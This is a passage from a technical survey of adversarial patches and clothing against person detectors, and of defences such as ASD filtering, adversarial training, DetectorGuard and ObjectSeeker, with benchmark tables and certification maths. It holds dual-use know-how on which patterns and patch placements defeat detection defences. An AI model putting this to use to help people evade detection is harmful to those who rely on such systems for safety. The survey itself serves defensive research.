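| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Feature norm clipping | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The single set succeeded in more than 64% of frames against each of the nine defences. SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same rates as the undefended detector, so they probably recognised nothing on the clothes as a patch. The first column shows how misleading a non-adaptive test can be, because on those results alone adversarial training would seem to have almost solved the problem.

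The test had only two wearers, both young and at least 178 centimetres tall. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames, many nearly identical because they come from the same videos. The confidence threshold of 0.5 also favours the attacker, since a threshold of 0.25 might have kept some of the missing boxes. But when the wearer faced the camera, the attack's success rate was above 80% against every defence, which is too high for these limitations alone to explain. Most defences did best from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

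The study also found that SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 88.5 to 48.5 when the rendered figure wore a random pattern. SAC did not reduce performance on the benchmark's clean images, so a defence can pass that test and still make a detector miss people in boldly patterned clothes.

### Combining a filter with a hardened detector

Zhang, Chang and colleagues tried to close the gap between filters and adversarial training by using both. Their filter, ASD, measures contrast at several scales. For a block of four pixels with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes

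h = ½ (b + d − a − c)

v = ½ (c + d − a − b)

q = ½ (a + d − b − c)

and combines them into a strength of √(h² + v² + q²). On a scale from 0 to 1, a block with 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right has a strength of 0.8, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has a strength of 0.1. ASD averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and blurs areas above 0.17. It then does the same at coarser scales, with the threshold adjusted to match. The detector processes the original image and three filtered versions, and NMS merges the results.

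An attacker can avoid the filter by using faint contrasts, so ASD passes its images to a Faster R-CNN trained with the recipe of Li and colleagues, which resists faint perturbations. The ASD researchers argue that any pattern that escapes the filter must be faint, but they prove only the converse, that a small change to the pixels produces a weak response in the filter. A large area of one flat colour also produces a weak response, however much it changes the image.

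The combination did well in tests anyway. These are the AP50 scores under adaptive attacks:

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD alone | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training alone | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| NAPGuard and adversarial training | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| LGS and adversarial training | 63.3 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| ASD and adversarial training | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

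The researchers tried three adaptive attacks on ASD with AdvPatch. One followed the gradients of the whole system, another penalised strong contrasts, and the last kept all brightness values within a range of 0.17. The last did the most damage to ASD alone, but the hardened detector scored 92.7 against it. This result is better evidence that the two parts complement each other than the proof is. A stronger attack may still exist, because the gradients can't directly show how a small change would move a region across the filter's threshold.

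On clean photographs from INRIA Person, the combination had an AP50 of 96.1, almost the same as an ordinary Faster R-CNN's 96.2. On COCO, the strict mAP fell from 37.4 to 34.9. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, but a version that filters the image only once took 23.3 milliseconds and scored 78.9 against AdvPatch.

Results on YOLOv8 were less convincing. The researchers had to replace its usual backbone to train it on attacked images, and the hardened model scored only 66.3 on clean photographs of people, compared with 96.0 for the hardened Faster R-CNN. Adding ASD raised its average under the four attacks from 47.7 to 57.8. LGS averaged 53.1 but did better than ASD against AdvCaT, so ASD's large advantage on Faster R-CNN may not carry over to the fast detectors that most cameras and drones use.

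## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a stated part of the output, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Without such a proof, a defence that has survived every adaptive attack tried so far may still be broken by a better one. For detectors, the proofs have so far covered only narrowly limited attacks, and they succeed for only some of the objects.

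### What has to stay the same

Certifying a classifier means proving that one label stays the same. A common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that wins most often. *Position* (2025) gives the size of perturbation up to which that label can't change:

r = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of how often the winner and the runner-up occur. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.25, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, then r is 0.32.

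Voting across noisy copies of an image doesn't work for a detector, because its list of boxes changes in length and order from one copy to the next, and two boxes on the same pedestrian rarely have identical coordinates. *LipSSD* (2026) lists location, matching and post-processing among the things a detection certificate has to cover, in addition to the class.

Researchers must first define when an object counts as "still detected" under attack. The strict definition requires that, for every allowed attack, the detector outputs a box with the right label and a minimum IoU with the true box. Certified recall is the share of true objects for which the proof succeeds, and certified AP is a guaranteed minimum for average precision.

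### The median of many noisy copies

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, presented the first certified defence for object detectors. It treats each box coordinate as a separate number and works with any detector, without retraining:

1. It makes 2,000 copies of the image with different random noise, and a second network removes most of the noise.
2. The detector processes every copy.
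3. The program groups the boxes by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sorts each group by location, so that the same place in the list usually refers to the same object.
4. For each place in the list, it returns the median of each coordinate and of the label.

Averaging would give a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the left edge of a box could lie anywhere from 0 to 640 and its average over the noisy copies is 320. With noise of 0.25 and a perturbation of size 0.25, the standard bound for averages allows it to move anywhere between 102 and 538, even if all the copies agreed. The bound for a median depends on how closely the copies agree. If the perturbation has size at most ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the results for the original image:

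lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

With ε and σ both 0.25, these are Φ(−1) and Φ(1), the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. To see why the upper limit holds, let y be the 84.1st percentile of the left edge, so that the edge lies at or below y in 84.1% of noisy copies. The attack shifts the distribution of copies by at most one standard deviation of the noise, and for Gaussian noise such a shift can reduce that share to no less than 50%. The median edge for the attacked image is therefore still at or below y. The same argument from the other side gives the lower limit.

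Each of the four coordinates now has a lowest and a highest possible value, which makes 16 extreme boxes. The program checks each one's IoU with the true box. If every side of a box measuring 100 by 200 pixels can move 10 pixels either way, the worst case is a box of 80 by 180, with an IoU of 0.72. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the object is certified if the label's upper and lower limits also agree.

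Chiang and colleagues used noise of 0.25 and a perturbation size of 0.36, which widens the range to the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. On COCO, YOLOv3 had an AP50 of 48.7 without the defence and about 32 with it, and its certified AP50 was about 4.2. Certified AP50 fell to 0.4 without the denoising network and to 1.2 without grouping. Faster R-CNN was slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 without the defence, but its certified AP50 was 1.5.

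The true minimum AP is probably higher than 4.2. The calculation of certified AP is conservative, and a DAG attack reduced recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is loose. But the attack estimated its gradients from five noisy copies at each step, so the attack may also have been weak.

A bigger problem is that the guarantee covers only very small perturbations. The size limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, a perturbation at the certified limit of 0.36, spread evenly, changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, a common maximum in the attacks described earlier, gives a length of about 35, nearly 100 times the certified limit.

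### A second model that raises an alert

Patches need a different kind of proof because they can change a few pixels by any amount. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model that only estimates where objects are. If the second model finds a cluster of object-like cells that none of the detector's boxes account for, the system raises an alert and returns no boxes.

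The second model is hard to fool because each of its cells depends on a square of just 33 by 33 pixels. With cells 8 pixels apart, the number of cells along one side that a patch 32 pixels wide can affect is at most

(32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8

The patch can therefore corrupt 64 of the 2,304 cells that cover a 416-by-416 image. The model also replaces negative scores with zero, so the attacker can erase evidence in those 64 cells but can't use them to cancel evidence from elsewhere.

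To certify an object, a program tries every patch position, sets all the scores the patch could affect to zero, and checks whether a large enough cluster remains inside the true box. If one always remains, either the ordinary detector reports a box over part of the object or the unexplained cluster triggers an alert, so the attacker can't hide the object silently. The proof doesn't cover the label, so it still holds if a pedestrian is labelled a bicycle.

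Using YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of objects against a patch far from the object, 18.6% against one nearby and 7.5% against one on the object itself. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raised the 24.6% only to 28.6%, so the second model was the main limitation. The defence hardly affected AP on clean images, but it raised a false alert on 4.0% of them, which would be about one a second in video at 25 frames a second.

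### Detection on half an image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for alerts by hiding parts of the image from the detector. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out a different side each time. This makes 120 masked images, in addition to the original.

If a patch doesn't cross a line, one of that line's two masks covers the patch completely, so the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in the visible half. The defence doesn't require knowing the patch's size, shape or position, but enough of the object has to remain visible for the detector to recognise it.

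The remaining difficulty is to merge the results without letting the attacker delete a good box. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image only if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. It combines the remaining boxes that overlap heavily into larger ones. Suppose a masked image yields a box over the upper half of a pedestrian whose true box measures 100 by 200 pixels. The masked box has an area of 10,000, so any box that displaces it must cover more than 6,000 of those pixels, or 30% of the pedestrian. If nothing displaces it, the final box covers at least half. In general, the guaranteed share of the object is

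(0.6 · |m| − |m outside t|) / |t|

where m is the masked box, t is the true box and |·| means area. A program computes this for every possible position of a patch of a given size, using only the masks that would cover the patch completely. It certifies the object if at least one box passes each time.

The table shows certified recall for a square patch covering 1% of the image, or 64 by 64 pixels in a 640 by 640 image. Both defences use the detector YOLOR. "Far" means that the gap between the patch and the object's box is more than a tenth of the image's width and height, and "over" means that the patch overlaps the box.

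| Dataset | Defence | Clean AP50 | Far | Near | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | ObjectSeeker, any label | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | ObjectSeeker, correct label | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any label | 69.8 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, correct label | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

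Without a defence, YOLOR scores 94.3 on PASCAL VOC and 70.3 on COCO, so both defences reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. The low figures for patches over the object are partly unavoidable, because nearly half of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, which can cover many of them. For comparison, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 82.0% for an ImageNet classifier that can raise warnings, also with a square patch covering 1% of the image.

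These percentages also count an object as detected if the final box covers any part of it, so even a box around the whole image would qualify. On KITTI, a driving dataset, certified recall against far patches was 82.3%, even though the confidence threshold had been set so that the detector found only 80% of objects on clean images by the usual IoU test. A stricter version of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against far patches. It certified 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

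Xiang and colleagues also tested the defence against two patches of half the size, using pairs of masks. Certified recall on PASCAL VOC was 51.7% for patches far from the object but only 5.1% for patches over it. They checked 200 images and a small sample of the possible patch positions, so these figures are estimates rather than full certificates.

### Lower accuracy with a floor

Zheng and colleagues compared both patch defences with uncertified ones in their benchmark. The table gives AP50 for people under T-SEA, a patch attack designed to transfer between detectors. NutNet is the filter that covers blocks it can't reconstruct well.

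| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 43.7 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 86.1 |

NutNet is clearly better against this attack, but its measured 87.4 has no guaranteed minimum, and adaptive attacks in the same benchmark weakened it. ObjectSeeker's 69.2 isn't guaranteed either. Only its certified recall is, and that is much lower for a patch worn on the body. But even an attacker who knows exactly how ObjectSeeker works can't hide a certified object with a patch of the assumed size.

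The guarantee is most useful where the operator can limit the attacker's options. In a warehouse where someone might stick a poster on a wall but can't attach anything to the workers, the figures for far patches apply. The guarantee does little against the patterned clothes that defeated nine other defences, because a mask that covers a whole outfit also covers most of the person. It also doesn't help with camouflage, because the detector has to recognise the object in a clean masked image before anything can be certified.

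A user may be able to combine the two approaches. ObjectSeeker's proof holds for any detector, so it would hold for one with NutNet built in, although the certified recall would need to be measured again. The benchmark tests the defences only one at a time.

### Speed and newer certificates

Median smoothing is far too slow for video. Even a detector that processes 100 images a second would need 20 seconds for the 2,000 copies of one frame. DetectorGuard took 54 milliseconds per image on two graphics cards, or about 18 frames a second, which is hardly slower than YOLOv4 alone. ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames a second, on eight graphics cards with images of 640 pixels and 10 lines in each direction instead of 30. Its certified recall against far patches was still 58.4%. A certified detector can thus run at video speed, but a small drone can't carry eight graphics cards. Defending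 against each additional patch also multiplies the number of masks.

Two methods from 2026 greatly reduce the computation that smoothing requires for classifiers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the random sampling with a calculation on the class probabilities, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate, in a single pass, the result of thousands of noisy runs. Both methods rely on class probabilities, so applying them to box coordinates would take further work.

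Other researchers calculate bounds through the network itself. With a budget of 8, a pixel of brightness 120 lies between 112 and 128, and a neighbour of 100 lies between 92 and 108, so their difference lies between 4 and 36. A program can carry these intervals through every layer to the output, but they tend to widen until they allow almost any answer. *VerifIoU* (2024) extended the method to the IoU of a single box around a runway and left NMS and YOLO to future work. According to *LipSSD*, Nirala and Sarkar have since certified a modified YOLOv2 for runways, on crops of 128 by 128 pixels. The YOLO test in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a much-reduced YOLOv2 and images of 52 by 52 pixels. It has 845 candidate boxes, a tenth as many as YOLO26, and requires only proof that at least one box still finds the object.

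ObjectSeeker's certificates also require a clean image and the true box, so an operator cannot use them while the system is running to check whether the defence protects the pedestrian in the current frame. They only show what share of the objects in a test set it protects. *MRCert* (2026) certifies images that may already contain a patch, but for classifiers rather than object detectors.
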